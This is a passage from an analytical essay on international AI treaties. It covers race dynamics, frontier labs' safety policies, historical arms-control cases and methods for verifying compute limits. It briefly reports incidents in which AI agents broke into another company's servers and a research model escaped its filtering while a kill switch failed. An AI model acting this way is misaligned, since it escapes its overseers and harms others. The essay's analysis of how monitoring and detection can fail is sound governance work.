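With these numbers, a majority vote works very well, and even requiring a party to persuade two others helps a great deal. Unanimity prevents reckless steps but gives every pessimist a veto. The Executive Council in MIRI's draft treaty has two members and acts by consensus, so at the same error rate, an unsafe relaxation of the cap would pass 1% of the time and a safe one would fail 19% of the time. That is a reasonable tradeoff if an unsafe relaxation could kill everyone.

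These figures hold only if the developers' errors are independent, which they probably are not. Frontier developers read the same papers, hire from one another and use similar safety tests. If all ten relied on one test that misleads its users 10% of the time, they would all be wrong together, and the chance of somebody going ahead would be 10% instead of 65%. If they were split evenly between two schools of thought, the chance would be 19%.

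Correlated errors make the unilateralist's curse milder, but they also make a majority vote less effective as a remedy. When everyone relies on the same faulty test, a majority vote approves the unsafe step 10% of the time, compared with 0.015% if their errors were independent. A body that decides for the group therefore needs members who reach their views in different ways, including some who don't build AI for a living. People who expect AI to go badly are less likely to work at a frontier developer, so the developers' shared error rate may also be higher than 10%.

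*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to using the idea to stop others from acting. The objection has some merit, since scientists and reformers have often been right to ignore a consensus, and when they were wrong, others could usually undo the damage. Bostrom and colleagues agree that the problem is worse when a step is irreversible. Their examples include Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. An AI system that escapes human control would be at least as hard to recall, so the past benefits of ignoring a consensus are a weak reason to do so here.

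### "Someone will build it, better us"

Belmark's government might accept all of this and still go ahead. Its best argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whatever Belmark does.
2. If Belmark joins in, it has a real chance of finishing first, and its joining won't make everyone else more reckless.
3. Belmark is more careful, or has better intentions, than whoever would otherwise finish first.
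4. Having finished first, Belmark can keep its system under control and prevent a worse one from following.

If all four are true, Belmark should build. A party can make this argument in good faith, and it can persuade people who are very worried about AI. The physicist Joseph Rotblat similarly kept quiet at first about the possibility of an atomic bomb, then confided in colleagues when war broke out because he thought Germany was probably working on one.

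Each premise can be false, however. The claim that somebody will build superintelligence anyway is partly self-fulfilling, because it becomes true if enough developers act on it. Suppose Belmark puts the risk of disaster at 10% if it builds superintelligence itself and 20% if its rival does. If the rival is certain to build, joining the race with an even chance of winning lowers the risk from 20% to 15%. But if the treaty has a 60% chance of holding as long as Belmark stays in, the risk of staying in is only 8%. Belmark should join the race only if it is more than 75% sure that the rival will build even if Belmark stays in the treaty.

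Even that assumes that joining doesn't make either project less safe. If competition made both projects cut corners and raised their risks by half, to 15% and 30%, the average risk would be 22.5%. Belmark would have made the world more dangerous by entering, even if its rival was certain to build.

The premise that it is the more careful party is the hardest for a government to judge. It knows its own intentions directly but its rival's mostly from intelligence reports. NIPP (2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that the United States has been far too slow to recognise China's "revisionist intentions". China's commerce ministry sees the United States as pursuing hegemony. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem.

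Finishing first may not be enough either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that Aschenbrenner's case for an American victory assumes that the United States could then intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. The paper says this could be difficult. If AI development has no end point, a careful winner may still be followed by careless builders.

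Every developer can make the same argument, because nothing in it is specific to Belmark. If ten developers each believe they are the most careful, at least nine are wrong, and all ten build. Each decision to build then gives the others evidence that somebody will build it anyway. The unilateralist's curse makes this worse, because the developer most likely to go ahead is the one that most overrates its own methods.

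Belmark could test its reasoning by asking whether it would accept the same argument from its rival. If it wouldn't, it needs to show that it is more careful than its rival, using evidence an outsider could check, such as the results of safety tests both countries had agreed on beforehand.

### Vague terms and unclear evidence

Some parties comply with a treaty as they read it but appear to others to be cheating. *Article VIII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, the earlier of the two related drafts, restricts improvements to the methods for creating frontier models if they would increase "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". An engineer who changes how a company trains its chatbot so that it uses less of a phone's battery has arguably made its use more efficient. A foreign inspector may consider this restricted research, even though the company sees it as an improvement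 to its phone app. The article also covers research into AI "beyond machine learning", which could include work on a university's rule-based program for scheduling trains.

Disputes like these would matter less if governments could see each other's motives, but they mostly see buildings, purchases and electricity use. Suppose Arland starts out 80% confident that its rival is complying. Then its satellites photograph the windowless building in the desert. Arland's analysts estimate that they would see something like it 90% of the time if the rival were cheating and 30% of the time if it weren't. The probability of compliance becomes

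$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 57\%$$

Arland still thinks its rival is probably complying. But with the payoffs in the table, it needed to be 67% confident of that to keep complying itself, so it begins its secret training run. If the rival notices, it will have better evidence of cheating than Arland had.

Even an unreliable inspection would change this. If inspectors had a 50% chance of missing a hidden data centre and found only a smelter, Arland's confidence would rise to about 73%, which is enough. If they had only a 5% chance of missing one, it would rise to 96%.

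Unclear evidence also makes harsh penalties risky. Abraham and colleagues examine a strategy called the grim trigger, in which one defection makes both countries race permanently. Fear of that outcome deters them from cheating. But if there is a 5% chance each year that an innocent act looks like a breach, the agreement has about a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years, even if nobody cheats.

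### Matching the remedy to the party

Inspections and monitoring give Arland, the fearful party, the information it needs to be more confident. Abraham and colleagues likewise stress verification that lets a country credibly show that it is complying. Arland's rival can also give it less to fear. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could lower the risk of an attack on its AI projects by showing that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other states. Penalties also help by making defection less attractive, but they are a poor substitute because a government that thinks its survival is at stake will accept a large fine.

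A ban with no route to an exception would force Belmark either to give up what it believes is a safer method or to leave the treaty. A better design would let Belmark take its evidence to a body that could approve the training run. That body would need enough independent members to catch a mistake that all the developers share. It would also have to approve some requests, or Belmark would have little reason to accept its refusals.

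Corvia, which counts compute differently from its neighbours, needs precise terms and somewhere to take a dispute. Numerical limits are clearer than words like "efficiency", but they encourage parties to look for ways round them. For example, 8-bit arithmetic would have escaped Miotti's cap. So the treaty also needs someone who can rule quickly on cases that its drafters missed. While Corvia waits for a ruling, it could pause its training run and keep what it has trained so far. This would delay the run but wouldn't force its neighbours to treat it as a breach.

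Drusa, the cheat, needs to expect a penalty larger than its gain.

An agreement has to provide for all four, since their breaches can look alike from outside. But other governments can learn something from how a party responds. If they offer Arland a tour of the smelter and it ends its secret run, fear was probably the reason. If Belmark refuses to show its safer method to any outside panel, they have grounds to treat it more like Drusa.

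## What companies and states have done when restraint was costly

In theory, a party acting out of fear should stop once it learns that its rival is complying, while one that trusts its own methods should carry on. Companies and states have only partly behaved this way. They often start dangerous projects partly out of fear, but tend to continue them after the fear has passed.

### Why two safety-minded companies joined the race

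In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first. They launched OpenAI that December. Altman was making the "better us" argument. The email is better evidence of what he believed than a press release would be, because he wrote it privately and it became public only in a later court case.

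OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years as a possible trigger. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is. Several of its staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and at the end of 2026 the two companies were still competing.

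Amodei writes that he wondered whether to work on AI at all, but concluded that a careful company could make the world safer than it would be without that company. His "race to the top" works partly through recruitment. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

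There is some evidence for this influence. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that adopted safety frameworks similar to the one Anthropic published in 2023, and note that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on such frameworks. But a strong new competitor also pushes the others to move faster, and we can't observe what would have happened since 2021 without Anthropic to see which effect was larger.

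The founding of these companies shows that people who fear a race may enter it, though it wasn't defection, since there was no agreement to break or refuse.

### Safety promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises to put safeguards in place before releasing a model that could significantly increase the risk of such harm, a level it calls "High". At the more dangerous "Critical" level, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

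The framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to prove that they are.

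Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a competitor's rate 3. The exception could let OpenAI drop to just above 3. A competitor with the same rule couldn't then drop to 2, because its safeguards would already be weaker than OpenAI's. The rule therefore prevents an endless race to the bottom, but the least careful developer determines how far the others can lower their safeguards. The condition about overall risk might keep OpenAI's safeguards higher, but OpenAI's own leaders judge whether they have met it.

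Anthropic's original policy seemed to go further. The company said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. But a footnote contained an escape clause. As Williams and Freund recount, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

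In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, making the same point about competitors "blazing ahead".

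This is close to Arland's reasoning, except that Arland had some evidence, a photograph of a suspicious building, whereas Anthropic changed its policy because of what it expected competitors to do.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had also acted slowly, and the strongest security standard it had considered was beyond what any company could achieve alone.

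The new policy still ties some restraint to competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
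| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and a competitor is careless, or the evidence is unclear | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

"Highly capable" is a high threshold, meaning roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI's help had doubled the pace of progress.

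The last row describes the most dangerous situation and probably the most common one, since companies can't see much of each other's work. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards and allowed the company to weaken them if competitors fell short, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards and adds more if competitors do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. If every developer adopted the new default, each could wait for proof that the others were being careful, and none would add safeguards first.

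Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later changed their minds. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also credit Anthropic with keeping its existing safeguards and publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models. But some people trusted Anthropic less afterwards. Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change, argued over whether Anthropic's earlier commitments had ever implied that it would pause while others continued.

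Anthropic abandoned a pledge of restraint for a reason consistent with good-faith defection out of fear. It broke no agreement, and it had always said that it would revise the policy. The change also suited its business, so the decision alone can't show how much the fear mattered.

### Companies that paused anyway

A few months later, both companies restrained themselves without waiting for the others. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI was pausing some of the work and slowing the model down.

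On 18 August OpenAI paused some training of its latest models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

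The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only partially, but its evidence that Astra had reached that level was preliminary, so this isn't a clear breach. The case shows how much depends on who decides that a threshold has been crossed. By November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a public model called GPT-6.2 Astra among the strongest in the world.

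The September pause followed another escape. On 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet, and OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says it now runs frontier training without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

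These pauses were partly self-interested, since a company may lose customers or face lawsuits if agents from its laboratory break into other people's servers. OpenAI also said it would hold off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Delaying the offering was probably a larger sacrifice than pausing for less than two weeks, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for the delay.

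No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. The company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By the same account, they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so the delay could use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

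### What one company's delay can buy

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think Anthropic's delay will have much less effect on AI's overall progress. According to Lifland, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The forecasters use a computer model of how AI speeds up its own development, run it with a wide range of assumptions, and compare when capabilities arrive with and without a given policy. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this particular delay.

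The effect is so small because engineers can keep testing ideas and improving existing models while the company postpones one training run. When they start that run, they can use what they learned in the six-week delay. Each day of postponement then gives the world between one and two extra hours.

In the same forecasts, requiring developers to wait a fixed time before using each new model for research works better. If developers kept to Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay an AI that could fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and one that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Both delays are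 well below the upper limits of 84 and 360 days, the combined length of six waits, because researchers keep using the previous model during each wait and it is only slightly worse.

All these results depend on a contested model of how AI research speeds up. If progress depended more on large training runs and less on small experiments, postponing a run would matter more. Even so, the model would have to be very wrong for two or three days to become the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

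Restraint by one company can still make its own models safer, give it practice in slowing down, and change what others expect. Suppose a competitor is 60% confident that Anthropic would keep an agreement but, like Arland with its rival, needs to be 67% confident. If it thinks a reliable company would accept a delay like this half the time and an unreliable one a fifth of the time, seeing the delay should raise its confidence to 79%.

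The signal works only if the delay is costly. If an unreliable company would also delay 40% of the time, the competitor's confidence rises to only 65%, which is not enough. Anthropic's share price rose on the news, so a competitor might well doubt that the delay cost the company much.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and was one of its three depositary governments. It then greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 Boris Yeltsin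 admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

Some of the people involved believed the United States was cheating too. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues didn't believe him and thought the Americans were just hiding the work better. In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that toured American sites and found no weapons programme. He resigned soon afterwards and moved to the United States.

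American conduct encouraged the suspicion. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had secretly kept a small stock of shellfish poison despite Nixon's order to destroy such toxins. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the FBI had also used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological programme. If he is right, the FBI helped persuade Moscow that the treaty was a sham.

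Alibek seems to have acted out of fear and changed his mind when he saw the evidence, though as a defector he also had reason to tell his new hosts an appealing story. The Soviet leadership's beliefs are much less clear. A government that mainly feared American cheating should have wanted inspections, but Moscow resisted them, and it built far more than defensive research required. The state seems to have violated the agreement in bad faith, even if many of the scientists who carried out the work were sincere.

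### The nuclear test moratorium

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. They signed no treaty and relied on parallel announcements. The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November, after the Western pause had begun, but President Eisenhower continued the American pause anyway. The pause then lasted almost three years.

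The terms of the pause in nuclear testing grew weaker over time. In December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did. France, an American ally that had never joined the pause, carried out four tests between February 1960 and April 1961.

On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, citing Western threats and the French tests. The first test came two days later, and more than fifty followed in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalls in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Khrushchev had told weapons scientists of the decision in July. Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues. The United States resumed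 underground tests in September.

Moscow broke no treaty, and the French tests gave it a real grievance. But it had prepared its tests in secret while its diplomats were still negotiating, and the size of the series suggests that it defected for military gain as well as to answer the West. Better inspections of American sites would probably not have prevented this, since Moscow wasn't accusing the United States of testing in secret.

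The American laboratory at Los Alamos had meanwhile run a series of secret experiments that produced a nuclear yield smaller than that of a pound of TNT. Eisenhower had approved them on the grounds that they weren't nuclear tests, though a Soviet inspector might well have disagreed. Like Corvia's lawyers, American officials had interpreted an unclear term in their own favour, and the secrecy meant that no outsider could object.

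### When the German threat had gone

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had learned that Germany was not close to building one. Joseph Rotblat, who had joined because of that fear, left Los Alamos around Christmas. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience.

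In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat gives several reasons why his colleagues stayed. Some wanted to see whether the theory was right before debating how anyone should use the bomb. Others hoped to end the war with Japan and save American lives, and a few who had doubts feared for their careers. He thought most left such questions to somebody else. Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, later regretted that he had not considered leaving when Germany surrendered, and said the idea hadn't been in the air.

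The scientists had no agreement to defect from, and the war with Japan gave them a serious reason to continue. Even so, their conduct is a reason to doubt that verification alone will stop a fearful party. They had about as good an assurance as a rival could ever get, and nearly all of them carried on. By then the project had acquired new purposes. Rotblat recalls General Leslie Groves, its military head, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

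This suggests that assurance works best early. If Arland's inspectors visit the smelter before Arland begins its secret run, they may prevent the run. A year later, Arland may have a half-finished model, a large staff and a general who wants to use the model for something else, all of which could make the run harder to stop.

### Why the Montreal Protocol held

The Montreal Protocol's members first agreed to halve their production and use of ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) over about a decade, and later agreed to phase them out completely. Every country eventually joined, and CFC production almost stopped.

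The incentives to cut CFCs were unusually good. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites an American government estimate that the United States would gain more than $1.3 trillion by cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, largely by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. Cutting was in the country's interest whatever others did, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance problem. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits in 1986, before governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

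Poorer countries had less to gain, so the members gave them ten extra years and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. When Russia and several of its neighbours admitted in 1995 that they would miss their deadline, the other members agreed a new timetable and helped pay for closing the factories. These countries were in breach because they couldn't comply in time, and treating them as cheats would have achieved little.

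Some producers broke the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The government had little reason to protect the producers, since factories making cheap insulating foam gave China no power over other countries.

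Advanced AI lacks most of these advantages. A company that gives up its best model has no equally profitable substitute to sell, and a government may see a hidden project as a route to dominance. But the features that members designed could carry over, especially extra time for late joiners and help for parties that admit they are in trouble.

### How far these cases can be trusted

Public statements are weak evidence of motive in these cases. Moscow cited Western threats in 1961 and Anthropic cited careless competitors in 2026, and each explanation was useful to the party that gave it. Private documents such as Altman's 2015 email are better evidence, though people can deceive themselves in private too. A sacrifice by the party is better still, particularly when the reason it gave for defecting has disappeared. Anthropic could provide such evidence by restoring its pause commitment once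 its competitors were bound by similar rules.

The choice of cases also biases the evidence. Historians know about the Soviet programme because people defected and a government fell, but a programme that stayed secret would look like compliance. Companies announce their pauses but have no reason to announce that they have speeded up. There is also an opposite bias, because little is written about a state that keeps a treaty for fifty years, so famous cases exaggerate how often agreements fail. Salmon's observation that states normally honour their treaties is a better guide to the overall rate, but most treaties require much less than giving up a technology that might decide who dominates the world.

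## Whether a breach could be detected in time

The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons programme for nearly twenty years after signing the ban. A treaty on advanced AI would fail if detection took that long, because a secret project might need only months to build something that nobody could undo. The other members would have to detect the breach and respond before the project succeeded.

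Suppose Drusa, a member that is cheating, needs 12 months to build a dangerous system in secret. The other members take 5 months to detect the project and 4 more to confirm the finding, agree on a response and carry it out. They finish in month 9, with 3 months to spare. Now suppose better AI tools halve the time Drusa needs. The others still finish in month 9, which is now 3 months too late. After detecting the project, they have 1 month to respond instead of 7.

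The 5-month figure is also probably an average. To leave 4 months for a response, the other parties must detect a 12-month project within 8 months and a 6-month project within 2. If evidence turns up at random, once every 5 months on average, they have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-month project in time but only a 33% chance of detecting the 6-month one.

### What each method can show

**Tracking chips** shows a treaty's members who has the computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this is feasible for new chips because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Officials could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

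Chips that companies sold before the treaty are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI used mostly public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. It matched only 15% of them to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

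Inspecting data centres lets officials count chips, check serial numbers and see whether machines are switched on. It doesn't show them what the machines are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) is fairly optimistic about verification overall, but warns that an inspector in the same room as a computer "can learn essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools.

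Inspectors can detect a breach more easily from people and records than from chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an unapproved training run would be very hard to hide from inspectors who could examine records, question employees and look over the equipment. It compares such a run to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. That seems right for a company with thousands of employees that has let inspectors in, but not for a secret site, where inspectors would have no such access.

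**Checking declared workloads** means testing whether chips are doing what their owner reported. Inspectors can rerun a sample of the work and compare the results, or they can measure the chips from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of a processor's electrical current while it was idle, training a model or running one. Kimpson fitted a detector to the permitted work alone so it would flag anything unfamiliar.

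The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time segments that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. Used as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. But the method depends on a complete, uncorrupted recording of the permitted work. Missing work causes constant alarms, which make the problem obvious, but a corrupt recording can cause the monitor to miss prohibited training without any sign of trouble, so inspectors would need to supervise the recording.

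Kimpson's monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the same rate held in a data centre with 10,000 individually monitored chips, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would need a way to combine the readings before accusing anybody. Still, a delay of seconds suggests that declared chips need not account for much of the 5 months in Drusa's example. Most of that time would be spent finding undeclared chips.

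Cryptography offers another way to check workloads. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it. Such proofs could help inspectors confirm that a data centre is running only approved models. But Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, so proving just 1% of a company's responses would nearly double its computing bill.

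What inspectors need to check depends on the treaty. Under a complete pause on training, they only have to establish that chips are running permitted models. A cap that allows smaller training runs is harder to verify, because inspectors also have to measure the training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into the easier task of verifying a complete pause. If engineers develop only the tools for that task, governments that would accept a slowdown but not a pause may have no way to verify a slowdown.

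States can gather intelligence without the suspect's permission by searching for data centres with satellites, following payments, intercepting messages and recruiting informants. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means and forbade interference with that monitoring. But Scher expects AI research to be harder to find than earlier weapons programmes, since chips and data centres are the only inputs that leave much physical trace.

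**Interviews and whistleblowers** can reveal what a building is for. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's staff. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country might oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, though a frightened researcher may say less with that official in the room. Scher's model for whistleblowers is an American programme that pays 10% to 30% of the money the government collects to people who report financial crime. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

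Developers could also report on themselves, but United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) cautions that self-reporting doesn't replace external oversight.

### Twenty-eight ways to check limits on research

MIRI's draft treaty limits research as well as compute, and research is much harder to check than chips. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft requires registration only for clusters larger than 16 H100s, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of eight.

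Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms that could help, many of them borrowed from other fields:

| What the mechanisms cover | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, international search warrants |
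| Declared companies and researchers | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, advance registration of research |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring what running models work on |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Better security for model weights and for research secrets |

Five of the 28, including all three in the last row, help prevent breaches but don't check for them. Others are already routine elsewhere. For instance, the US nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

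Scher has the most confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for detecting secret projects. For declared companies, Scher prefers software that checks code and experiment records and calls in a human only when it finds something suspicious. The software would have to resist manipulation, and inspectors would need proof that the company had run it on everything. Scher also sees particular value in reviewing the training code on large declared clusters. A secret group may discover a better training method on a few chips, but it will want a large cluster to exploit the method, and reviewers could then spot that the method was unapproved.

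Automation makes some of these mechanisms less useful. Today a secret project needs skilled people as well as chips, and Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research. Once AI can do most of the work, the project needs few experts, leaving fewer people who could be interviewed or become whistleblowers. Inspectors could monitor AI systems more intrusively than they could monitor people, because doing so raises fewer legal and moral objections, but only on chips they know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easy the restrictions would be to verify.

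### When a method stops working

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: making sure that registered data centres obey the rules, bringing all new chips into registered data centres, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They ask how effective each job remains as the compute needed for a dangerous system falls. A policy's *enforcement breaking point* is the compute threshold at which it stops being effective. If a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips, a search that can find any site with 10,000 is good enough. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 1,000, the search has passed its breaking point because it could miss a site large enough for the project.

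Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail. Inspectors monitor every chip in a registered data centre and can cut the power if they remain in doubt. If officials lose track of new chips, they can, as a last resort, halt production at the few factories that make them. There is no such fallback for a hidden site, and smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

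In one test, software examining satellite images recognised every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. By one estimate, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, so a search for small sites also has far more buildings to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten can't exclude a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state is deliberately hiding it, though they think one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

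These sizes are far above the draft treaty's limit of 16. At full capacity, 10,000 H100s would pass the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day and could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap, in about four months. The treaty's members therefore couldn't enforce the cap with satellites alone and would depend heavily on sales records and informants.

Detection may also start to fail soon. If a dangerous project needs 100,000 H100s today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, it will drop to 10,000 in just over two years. If a ban on research slowed the fall to one-third a year, the same drop would take nearly six years.

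The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which could make a policy fail well before it reaches its technical limit. Still, their analysis gives governments a good reason to start tracking chips before they agree on anything else. If every new chip goes straight into a registered data centre, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins. Each year that tracking is delayed leaves more chips for them to find.

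### Gan's model of a shrinking window

Even if hidden sites don't get smaller, a pause may become harder to police the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. They agree to stop making AI more capable for 36 months while continuing their safety research. When they stop, the leader's AI can already automate the engineering part of AI research. At full speed, the leader would have needed another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

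If the follower cheats while the leader keeps its promise, Gan puts the time the follower needs to catch up at twelve months, rather than the six one might expect. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or learning what the leader already knows. As the gap narrows, there is less left to learn from the leader.

To see this in numbers, call the gap between them 100 points. Each month the follower gains 3.4 points through its own research and closes 13.3% of the remaining gap through diffusion. At first it gains 16.7 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it lasted. When the gap is down to 50, the follower gains only 10 points a month, and near the end it gains little more than 3.4. If *G* is the gap, *a* the follower's own progress per month and *δ* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the time to catch up is

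$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

With these numbers, *T* is about 12 months. The formula assumes that the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. In Gan's full model, that research accelerates, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

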